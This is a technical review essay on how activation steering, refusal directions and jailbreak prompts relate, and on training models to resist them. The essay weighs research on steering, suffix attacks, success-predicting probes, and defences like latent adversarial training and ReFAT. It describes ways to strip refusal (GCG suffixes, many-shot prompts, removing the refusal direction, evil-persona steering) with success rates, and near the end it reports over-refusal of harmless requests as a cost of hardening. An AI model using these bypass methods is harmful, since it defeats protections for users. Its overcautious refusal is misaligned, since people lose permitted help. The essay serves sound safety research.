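Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that activation steering almost surely puts a model into internal states that no prompt can reach.

Prompts are countable, and a limited context window allows only finitely many, although the number is enormous. Internal states are vectors of real numbers and fill a continuous space. Prompts can therefore produce only isolated points in that space, and a random vector added to one of these points has zero probability of landing on another.

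A steering vector isn't random, however. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means from the same model's states, so steering with it might produce a state that a prompt can reach. It would if they used only one harmful and one harmless prompt. The vector would then be the harmful state minus the harmless one, and subtracting it from the harmful state would give exactly the harmless state, which the harmless prompt already reaches.

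To exclude such coincidences, Mishra and colleagues rely on a 2025 paper by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last position. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The first case is impossible because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Developers start training from random weights, which almost surely lie outside the zero-volume set, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

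Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states produced by 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same method to the distance between a steered state and a prompt's state. They prove that the two states almost surely differ when the steering vector is a difference of means with at least two prompts in each group. Someone could still choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would then almost surely differ at the next.

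The proof assumes that no position has the same token in every prompt of a group. Chat templates break this assumption by putting the same tokens at the start and end of every prompt. The proof can probably be repaired, because subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the shared tokens contribute on their own.

The theorem also treats states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than that, so some long prompts must share a state. The researchers acknowledge that their theorem does not cover the coarser rounding known as quantization, although experiments on a Llama model with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

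### Failed inversions and many examples

Mishra and colleagues tested their conclusion on three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one vector that removes refusal and another that makes the model adopt an evil persona, with ten prompts for each.

The researchers first tried to recover prompts from states with an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead took the token with the nearest state at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model gave its unsteered reply.

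This failure is less informative than it looks. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so prompts can produce at most one state there per token in the vocabulary. Steering also shifts the state at that position, and the result is very unlikely to match any of them. Prompts can reach far more states at the last position, because the state there can depend on the whole prompt, but the algorithm never reaches that position.

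The second test allowed longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests placed before the real one, as in many-shot jailbreaking. With 32 to 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing. But its states on the request and reply were closest to the steered states with no examples, and moved further away as the number of examples grew. In the other two models, the distance stayed nearly constant or rose slightly.

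The researchers conclude that many-example prompts and steering stop refusal in different ways. The distance between the states they produce is weak evidence for this, because a long prefix also changes parts of the state unrelated to refusal. For example, if the refusal direction is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a plain harmful request produces the state $(4, 2)$, that state's projection onto $r$ is 4. Steering by $-4r$ moves it to $(1.6, -1.2)$, which has a projection of 0. A jailbreak prompt that produced the state $(7, -5.25)$ would also have a projection of 0, but its state would be 6.75 from the steered state, farther than the plain request's state, which is 4 away.

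The success rates are also uncertain because the researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In one sample with 64 examples, the Llama model was asked for a program to break into a secure network but instead described one to promote the network.

A smaller test shows more directly that the same output can come from different states. When the researchers told the Llama model to copy the steered reply, it did so word for word, but its states on those words did not match the steered ones.

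### How close is close enough?

The theorem rules out only exact matches between a steered state and the states prompts can reach. Prompts are countable, but a countable set can come arbitrarily close to a point it doesn't contain. For example, fractions are countable and none equals the square root of 2, but 1.41421 is within 0.00001 of it. A limited context window means there is a smallest gap between a steered state and the reachable ones, but the theorem doesn't show how large that gap is. Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work.

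A small gap between a steered state and the state a prompt produces may not matter, because next-token probabilities change smoothly with the internal states. If the steered state lies inside the complying region, not on its edge, every state close enough to it will also lead to compliance. A jailbreak can also work by producing states far from the steered one, as long as they lie in that region.

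The one suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied shows that text alone can lower a state's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions. This matters more for explaining how jailbreaks work than the lack of an exact match, although the measurement doesn't cover the state's other dimensions.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, found that added text could almost perfectly reproduce the effect of steering a model to answer in German, but could only partly reproduce the effect of steering it away from refusal. How well a prompt can reproduce the effect of editing a model's internal states therefore seems to depend on the behaviour.

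Two prompts with the same meaning also fail the standard of exactly equal internal states. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how far apart the states are when different instructions ask Llama-3.2-3B for the same trait, flattering agreement with the user. They also trained a steering method to imitate the instructions. From layer 10 on, the steered states were closer to the prompted states than the states from equivalent instructions were to each other.

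The imitation worked by steering each token by a different amount, because instructions shift the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. When Heyman and Vandeputte did this in a single layer, the states in that layer ended up further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but later layers reduced the gap. Mishra and colleagues measured distances at the layer they steered, so the difference they found between prompting and steering may be larger than the one that remains when the model chooses a word.

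Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show how an edit to a model's internal states can have exactly the same effect as a prompt without producing the same states. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads from earlier positions. Suppose it reads the values 2 and 4, each with weight 1, and a user adds a token with value 10 and weight 2. The output becomes $(2 + 4 + 20)/4 = 6.5$. A researcher could get the same output without the added token by changing the second position's value to 8 and its weight to 3, since $(2 + 24)/4 = 6.5$. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, such an edit always exists for a single head when all the other states are held fixed, but they do not claim that a whole model can be matched this way.

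### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, take nearly the opposite view from Mishra and colleagues. They argue that examples in a prompt and steering both change how strongly the model believes that some concept applies, such as that it should answer as a narcissist. In the terms of Bayesian statistics, steering changes the model's prior belief and the examples add evidence. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers in character, $m$ the steering strength and $N$ the number of examples, then

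$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$, $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are numbers fitted to each case. With $b = -4$, $a = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples before it is equally likely to answer in or out of character. Steering at strength 2 reduces this to 4 examples. Near that point, a small change in either the steering or the number of examples can change the model's behaviour sharply.

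The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas, up to 128 examples, and yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The predicted number of examples at which the persona takes over had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed number.

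Mishra and colleagues reply that the two methods can't be equivalent inside the model, because steering leads to states that no set of examples reproduces. But Bigelow and colleagues only need the methods to have the same effect on one quantity, the strength of a belief. In the earlier example of a model that refuses when two numbers add up to more than 4, the states $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ are different but have the same sum, so they lead to the same decision. Both papers can be right if examples and steering change the sum by changing different numbers.

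The formula's good fit doesn't establish that such a shared quantity exists. Two unrelated mechanisms that each added to the final score for "Yes" would produce the same pattern. The fit is also for average answers to persona questions, not refusals of harmful requests. A more direct test would check whether the projection onto the steering vector rises with the number of examples at the rate the formula predicts.

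### A model that resisted a prompt but not steering

Mishra and colleagues separated the two kinds of access more sharply by testing a simple jailbreak that needs no access to internal states and steering against refusal, both on 572 harmful requests. One of the models was a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal states during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway.

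| Model | No attack | Simple prompt attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

An evaluator testing the standard model would have reached much the same conclusion with either steering or the prompt attack. But an evaluator who used only steering on the specially trained model would have concluded that it was almost defenceless, even though the prompt attack never worked on it. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend that safety tests report the two kinds of attack separately.

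The 0% comes from one fixed attack, so other prompts could still produce the steered behaviour. The researchers scored the replies by looking for refusal phrases, so the 91% may include incoherent or useless text. The comparison does show that success under steering is a poor predictor of whether a given prompt attack will work.

### What edits can show about jailbreaks

The fourth premise is that jailbreaks succeed because they move the state across the boundary. The theorem of Mishra and colleagues doesn't contradict this premise, because a jailbroken state is by definition one that a prompt can reach. A common argument for the premise starts from the finding that pushing states along a direction ends refusal, and concludes that jailbreaks work by moving states along that same direction. The theorem does weaken this argument.

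The argument depends on how far an edit must move the internal state to end refusal. Suppose plain harmful requests have projections between 3 and 5 onto a refusal direction, and jailbreak prompts between 1 and 2. If refusal ends when an edit lowers the projection to 2.5, the jailbreaks lower it enough to explain their success. If refusal ends only at −4, these jailbreaks never lower the projection that far, and their success needs another explanation. A researcher can check this by reporting the range of projections that real prompts produce, without proving which states are reachable.

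By this standard, the role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues is better evidence than most steering results, because they restored the contrast that the role-play prompts had removed. Copying states between runs, as Hu and colleagues did, gives less clear evidence. Each copied state comes from an actual prompt, but there may be no prompt that produces it together with the unaltered states around it. The weakest evidence comes from steering at strengths chosen only because they change the model's behaviour.

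Even an edit of the right size changes only one part of the state, whereas a jailbreak prompt changes many. The many-example prompts could have stopped Llama from refusing by lowering the projection onto the refusal direction, as steering does, or in some way that doesn't depend on lowering it. The distances that Mishra and colleagues measured fit both explanations. If the projection stayed high while the model complied, that would be evidence against the fourth premise for this type of jailbreak.

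## Predicting which attacks succeed

The fifth premise is partly that knowing the refusal boundary helps to predict which attacks succeed. "Predict" can mean several things. A researcher can fit a formula to attacks with known outcomes, which explains those outcomes but may not work for other attacks. It is harder to find a formula that also works on attacks left out of the fit. Forecasting is harder still, because the researcher must commit to an answer before anyone runs the attack on the model.

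### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix on one small model suppressed the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked whether suffixes that suppress it more strongly also succeed more often. They studied four models, Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they used GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, or 10,000 suffixes in total. They then tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human assistant agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

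Let $x$ be the internal state for the plain request, $x'$ the state after adding the suffix, and $r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length one. Ball and colleagues relate success to three quantities:

- **Alignment with refusal**, $r \cdot x$, is the plain request's projection onto the refusal direction.
- **Push**, $r \cdot x - r \cdot x'$, is how far the suffix lowers that projection.
- **Right-angle shift**, $\lVert (x' - x) - r\,(r \cdot (x' - x)) \rVert$, is how far the suffix moves the state in all other directions.

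Suppose $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a suffix moves the state from $(4, 2)$ to $(3, -1)$. The alignment is 4 and the new projection is 1, so the push is 3. The movement is $(-1, -3)$. Subtracting the part along $r$, $(-1.8, -2.4)$, leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has length 1, so the right-angle shift is 1.

The final projection equals alignment minus push, and it determines the margin from a flat boundary. If only this margin matters, an attack should be less likely to succeed as alignment rises and more likely to succeed as push rises, and the right-angle shift should make no difference.

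### What the regression found

Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which relates the probability of success $p$ to the three quantities:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{alignment} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{push} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{shift} + \dots$$

They rescaled each quantity to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make the coefficients comparable. The remaining terms are products of two quantities, plus adjustments for requests that are unusually easy to jailbreak and for unusually strong suffixes. In the table, "n.s." marks coefficients that are not statistically significant, and the last column gives the share of variance explained by the measured quantities and their products.

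| Suffixes made on → tried on | Alignment | Push | Right-angle shift | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna → Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 → Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen → Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) | 4% |

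The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. When the other two quantities are at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds in Qwen by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21. For a typical request and suffix, this raises the fitted probability from 2.9% to 39%. In Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and raises the probability from 0.14% to only 0.41%.

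The results for alignment and push mostly fit the boundary-crossing account, and they provide much broader evidence than a single suffix could. Push has a clear positive effect within all four models, and alignment has a clear negative effect within all but Llama 3.2.

The right-angle shift has a smaller effect, and its sign depends on the model. When Ball and colleagues considered it alone, larger shifts correlated with more success in all four models. In Vicuna and Llama 2, the sign reversed once the regression included push and alignment. This is probably because suffixes that push a state far along the refusal direction also tend to move it in other directions.

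In Llama 3.2, the three measured quantities explain 19% of the variance. Adding adjustments for individual requests and suffixes raises this to 66%, so requests and suffixes differ in ways that the three quantities don't capture. None of the quantities had a significant effect for Qwen suffixes on Llama 3.2, but this is less informative because very few of those suffixes worked.

The study also tried to predict success from text alone, using the similarity in meaning between a new request and the one a suffix was made for. This similarity, as measured by a separate language model, explained at most 0.6% of the variance. The result rules out one simple alternative to internal states but provides little evidence about text classifiers trained to predict success.

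### Push is not a forecast

A researcher can measure push only by running the request and suffix through the model. The measurement is available before the model replies, so a monitor could use it, but it can't identify dangerous suffixes before anyone tries them. Alignment is the only one of the three quantities that a researcher can measure without the suffix, and on its own it was significantly related to success only in Vicuna. Ball and colleagues fitted the regression to all the pairs, with none held out, so the 69% describes how well the regression fits known outcomes.

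The study tested whether changing the geometry changes the outcome. It used Vicuna to reword each request ten times and compared the change in alignment with the change in success. The correlation was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Both have the expected sign, but they correspond to less than 1% and about 3% of the variation.

When the search for suffixes took push into account, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, and when it took the right-angle shift into account, success rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Each higher figure is the best of six results that the researchers compared. These small gains may mean that push matters less than the regression suggests, or that the altered search did not increase push much. Either way, they only weakly support the fourth premise, that the movement is why jailbreaks succeed.

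### Attacks left out of training

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes on five open models to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed, using the model's state at the last token of the prompt. The study used 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods. On held-out attempts from the same methods as the training attempts, accuracy was over 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

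The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing, though accuracy was consistently higher for Ministral 8B. The results below chance suggest that a pattern predicting success for some attacks can predict failure for another. Small samples may also have contributed. In Llama 3.2 3B, even the best method succeeded on only 14% of requests, which left few successes to test on.

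If different attacks leave different combinations of harmfulness and refusal signals, as Chua and colleagues found, probes should transfer poorly between attack methods. Still, when Kirch and colleagues used non-linear probes to guide changes to the internal states, compliance with harmful requests rose or fell as intended. A feature can therefore influence whether a model complies without reliably predicting which unfamiliar attacks will work.

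### The same attack under different system prompts

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* holds the attack fixed and varies the system prompt. In its first set of conditions, the model receives either no added prompt or one of five that describe a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable. The conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2 7B from 2% to 58%, while the agreeable one lowered another attack's rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. The effect of a personality varied between models and attacks, so a forecast made for a model without its system prompt could be badly wrong once the prompt is added.

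The study's probe separates successful from failed attempts in Llama-2 13B. The researchers averaged the projections onto the probe's direction for each of the six conditions. These averages correlated at 0.94 with the conditions' success rates.

This correlation follows almost automatically once the probe separates successes from failures. Suppose every success had a projection of 1 and every failure −1. A condition with 38% success would average −0.24, and one with 6% would average −0.88. The correlation across conditions would be perfect, regardless of how the probe separated the attempts.

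How the probe was validated therefore matters more than the correlation. It was tested with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts and repeatedly trains on four and tests on the fifth. The parts were balanced by outcome, but the six versions of a request could be split between them, so the probe could have learned which requests tend to succeed.

A better test used 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as ones for a philosophy tutor and a performance engineer. Attack success rates under these prompts ranged from 4% to 64%. The probe wasn't retrained on these prompts, but it still ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one 89% of the time. Average projection accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rate between prompts (a correlation of 0.61), compared with 88% for the original conditions. So the signal carries over to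 new system prompts, but it is weaker. The model and the attack were the same as in training, so this doesn't show that the direction would help predict whether a new attack succeeds.

The researchers repeated the original analysis on Llama-2 7B and found a correlation of 0.98, but the same arithmetic applies to that result. They do not claim that the direction causes the differences in success.

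### Refusal before the first word

Some probes are much more accurate on an easier task. *Refusal Before Decoding* trained a probe at every layer of three models to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The best linear probes in the first half of the layers were 99.2% to 99.5% accurate on test prompts.

To prevent shortcuts, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa, so that style would be a less reliable clue. They also grouped prompts with similar meanings and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. They chose the best layer by its test accuracy, but many layers scored almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

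However, the labels record whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the probed model refused it, and most of the test prompts were plain requests rather than jailbreaks. If a model recognised a jailbreak as harmful but answered it anyway, a predictor that expected refusal would be wrong, and these tests would not detect the error. One of the three models, Qwen3Guard, is a safety classifier, so it is unsurprising that its states separate harmful from harmless prompts.

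Linear probes were already 88% to 89% accurate after the first layer. The model has done little processing by then, so much of the signal probably comes from vocabulary. The paper acknowledges that differences in which prompts each model refuses may have contributed to the high accuracy in early layers.

The study also used its probes to guide an existing automated jailbreak search. In the two smaller models, reversing the probes' guidance left the search's success rate about the same.

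### Scoring a model without letting it reply

A developer may want to know which of several models is easiest to jailbreak, rather than which prompt will work. Testers usually find out by red-teaming, which means attacking each model and judging its replies. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring models from their internal states on prerecorded dialogues, without generating any text.

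They use four kinds of dialogue: ordinary conversations ($B$), jailbreaks ($J$), plain harmful requests ($P$), and jailbreaks in which refusals replace the assistant's recorded replies ($R$). They read the model's states just before each assistant turn and fit a region to the states from ordinary conversations. For each step of a dialogue, they measure the angle between the state's movement and the direction straight out of this region. An angle near zero means the state is moving directly away from ordinary conversation.

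Next, they compare the distributions of angles in two kinds of dialogue, using a measure of difference called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. With $D_s(J, B)$ for the divergence between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations at stage $s$ of the dialogue, the model's safety score is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\sum_s D_s(J, B)}{\sum_s D_s(P, B)} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\min_s D_s(J, R)}{\max_s D_s(J, R)}$$

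The left fraction is large when jailbreaks differ from ordinary conversation about as much as plain harmful requests do, and the right fraction is large when the jailbroken and refused versions of a dialogue stay distinct throughout.

Lin and colleagues report that the resulting rankings agree closely with red-teaming across more than 40 models. The values in their appendix don't support this. For 35 models, the appendix lists both fractions and an overall safety score from red-teaming. If the fractions are combined using the formula, only about 55% of pairs of models fall in the same order as their safety scores, compared with 50% by chance. Llama 3 8B has the lowest combined score, 0.16, but the third-highest safety score. Two models have identical fractions, so the table may contain errors. The agreement may also be better within families of similar models, which the paper plots separately.

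The method uses less than 1% of the tokens and running time that red-teaming does. The token comparison favors the method, though, because it counts a whole pass over a recorded dialogue as a single token.

Lin and colleagues came closest to a forecast when they fine-tuned one model many times, towards either safer or more harmful replies, and tracked the divergences and the model's behaviour during training. By one comparison, the divergence between jailbreaks and their refused versions changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs towards safety. It was not an early sign of unsafe replies, since it changed before the rate of such replies in 45% of runs and after it in 48%.

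### A rival that uses only answers

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict the same kind of model-level result without access to internal states. They give the same prompts to many models and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so models that give similar answers end up close together. They then estimate a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours.

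They tested this on 79 models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4o. In each of 200 random splits, they used 50 models to build the predictor and the other 29 to test it. They compared it with simple alternatives, including the average rate for models from the same provider and the new model's own rate on a small sample of attacks.

The best-known result is for identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. Combining the neighbours' rates with the new model's own results on 50 of the 2,622 test prompts scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the neighbours' rates alone and about 0.25 for random ranking. The score is the share of correct identifications, averaged over different thresholds.

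At that size, most of the predictive power came from trying the 50 prompts, which received 84% of the weight on average. The neighbours helped more when the researchers could try only one to five prompts. Harmless prompts were about as useful for finding neighbours as a typical category of harmful ones. The test covers new models but not new attacks, because the researchers drew the sample from the same collection they used to measure the full success rate.

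A method based on internal states should at least beat an estimate from a handful of attacks, which would also take little compute. Lin and colleagues compare their scores with red-teaming results but not with such an estimate.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test of whether the boundary predicts attack success would use attack methods that appeared after the researchers had settled on their predictor. Kirch and colleagues came closest by testing on held-out methods, but their results were poor. Researchers could also measure how far a new suffix pushes the model's internal states on a few requests, then predict its success on many others. This would show whether the relationship Ball and colleagues found holds beyond the data they fitted.

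The researchers would also need to run the test on new models. A probe trained on one model's states can't simply be applied to another's, so they would have to decide in advance which prompts to use for finding the direction, how to choose the layer and how to set the threshold. If they made any of these choices after seeing the outcomes, they would again only be explaining known results.

A fixed threshold matters because most attacks fail. In the data from Kirch and colleagues, the median attack method succeeded on 4% of requests in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 40 would succeed and the probe would flag 32 of them, but it would also flag 192 of the 960 failures, so only 14% of its warnings would be correct. Accuracy alone is a poor measure because a rule that always predicts failure would be 96% accurate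 without identifying a single successful attack. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures in their data, which prevents that rule from scoring well but makes a probe's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice.

Finally, the predictor would have to beat predictors that don't use the model's internal states. One is a classifier trained on the text of the same prompts and their outcomes. Another is a table of how often each request has been jailbroken before. Comparing a probe with this table would show whether the probe has learned anything beyond which requests are easy to jailbreak. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that counting words and phrases can be nearly as accurate as a probe. If a text classifier predicts which new attacks succeed just as well, the boundary may still help to explain jailbreaks, but a developer would not need it to predict them.

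## Training models to hold the boundary

According to the fifth premise, knowing the boundary also helps developers harden models. HARC does this by training the harmfulness and refusal signals directly. Most other methods disturb a model's internal states during training in ways that would normally make it comply, and teach it to refuse anyway.

### Disturb, then refuse

Adversarial training, as Shah and colleagues describe it, is a loop with two steps: search for inputs that make the model fail, then train the model on them. The search is slow for text because it has to try out separate tokens. Latent adversarial training searches among internal states instead. These can change by any small amount, so the search can follow gradients directly. Its objective is

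$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta\big(h(x)+\delta,\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the internal states that a harmful request $x$ produces, $y$ is a refusal, and $\delta$ is a disturbance of length at most $\varepsilon$. The loss $L_\theta$ is high when the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns the refusal a low probability. The inner optimization searches for the disturbance that makes refusal least probable, and the outer one adjusts the weights to make refusal probable despite it.

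The effect of this training on the boundary should depend on the disturbance. Suppose a model refuses when a state's projection onto $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ exceeds 2. The state $(4, 2)$ has a margin of 2, so a disturbance of length 3 can carry it across. Training against all disturbances of that length would push the margin above 3. But removing the direction altogether sets the projection to zero however wide the margin is, so a model trained against this has to learn to refuse on other grounds.

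The earlier model that refuses when two numbers add up to more than 4 shows how this could work. It refuses at $(3, 3)$ but complies at $(0, 3)$. If training sets the first number to zero and still rewards refusal, the model might learn to refuse whenever either number exceeds 2. A jailbreak would then have to lower both numbers. But the model would also refuse at $(3, 0)$, where it used to comply, and some harmless requests may produce that state.

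### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the model's internal states at the prompt's tokens in four layers during training, searching for the change that made a prewritten harmful reply most probable. Earlier versions of the method only made the desired reply less probable, and they protected models much less well against some attacks.

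In Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG, and from 48.8% to 6.8% for attacks that supply the opening of a harmful reply. Refusal training without disturbances lowered these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so it accounts for most of the improvement. The full method also disturbed the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so the separate effect of the deeper disturbances is hard to judge. On Llama-2 7B, the training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, a method that runs GCG throughout training.

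Later tests found that trained models resisted some attacks but not others. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, GCG attacks on a Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training succeeded only 2.0% of the time, but CodeAttack prompts succeeded 49.2% of the time. Removing the refusal direction led to harmful answers 91.0% of the time, almost the same as the 92.5% for the original model. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that a model resisted a simple prompt attack but not steering.

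In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how an earlier, untargeted version of this training changes the internal states of Llama-2 7B. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they subtracted the harmless prompt's internal state from the harmful one's. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation among these differences. The first two directions accounted for about 54% of the variation in the standard model and about 74% after latent adversarial training. The training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal out.

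Abbas and colleagues also removed each model's own refusal direction and tested 520 harmful requests. The latent-trained model refused 16.9% of them, the standard model 20.4%, and a model trained with disturbed input embeddings 38.1%. They conclude that latent training makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. The difference between the latent-trained and standard models is small enough to be chance, but the latent-trained model clearly refused fewer requests than the one trained with disturbed embeddings.

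### Removing the refusal feature

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) skip the inner search for attacks. They argue that jailbreaks generally work by suppressing the "refusal feature", the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. If so, removing this feature during training can simulate an attack.

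They tested the argument on Llama-3-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates. On average, all four attacks shifted the states away from refusal along this feature, far more than chance would explain. They then set the jailbroken states' projection onto the feature to its average for the plain harmful requests, and most of the jailbreaks stopped working. This is some of the better evidence for the fourth premise, because it covers several attacks and bases the size of the correction on real prompts.

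The same reset barely changed the models' scores on ordinary questions, which is puzzling because Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. Perhaps the reset causes refusal only when something else in the model's internal state also indicates harm.

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible disturbance. For each prompt, they compared the feature with 99 random vectors of the same length, and features from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak test because a random vector barely changes a state's projection onto the refusal direction, so almost any direction that affects refusal would rank above it. Comparing the feature with a disturbance found by gradient search would have been a stronger test.

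The training itself, known as ReFAT, works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, the system runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recomputes the difference of means at each layer.
2. With probability one half, it subtracts this difference from the states for the harmful requests in a batch, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. It adjusts the weights to make a written refusal more probable, whether or not it has disturbed the states.
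4. It also trains the model on helpful answers to harmless requests, always without a disturbance.

If the model's internal states average $(5, 5)$ for harmful requests and $(2, 1)$ for harmless ones, the difference is $(3, 4)$. Subtracting this difference during training moves the average harmful state onto the average harmless one, so the model has to use other evidence of harm to refuse. After training, the model runs without the subtraction.

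The table gives attack success rates for the original model, after ordinary refusal training on the same data, and after ReFAT.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1% → 28.3% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 57.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 54.7% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 29.1% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 43.4% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 29.5% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 1.5% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 50.1% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 11.8% → 6.5% |
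| Handwritten templates | 7.1% → 7.2% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 15.3% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% → 9.9% |
| Removing the feature | 53.3% → 50.8% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 70.0% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 44.2% → 18.8% |

Compared with ordinary refusal training, the disturbance helped most on average against removal of the feature, the attack it imitates. Among the prompt attacks, it helped most on average against GCG, where ordinary refusal training had hardly any effect. It added nothing against handwritten templates in Gemma. On Llama, latent adversarial training did better than ReFAT against GCG (9.1%) but much worse against removal of the feature (45.0%). ReFAT also takes relatively little compute, needing about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. Scores on MMLU changed by less than one percentage point.

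Some GCG suffixes still worked on the trained Llama model, often by making it switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the instructions they used to compute the feature were too uniform.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Yu and colleagues report almost no increase in over-refusal. On XSTest, compliance rose from 97.2% to 97.6% in Llama and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, trained their own ReFAT models and found a much larger increase. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 10.0% to 29.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 22.5% to 45.7% in Mistral 7B.

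Part of the disagreement may come from the training data, since Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest examples and tested on others from the same set. Their way of measuring compliance may matter more, because they used three classifiers that were built to assess harmful replies and may not recognise refusals reliably. They found that the published Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training complied with 98.0% of XSTest prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), which looked for refusal phrases instead, reports 60.0% for what is probably the same model.

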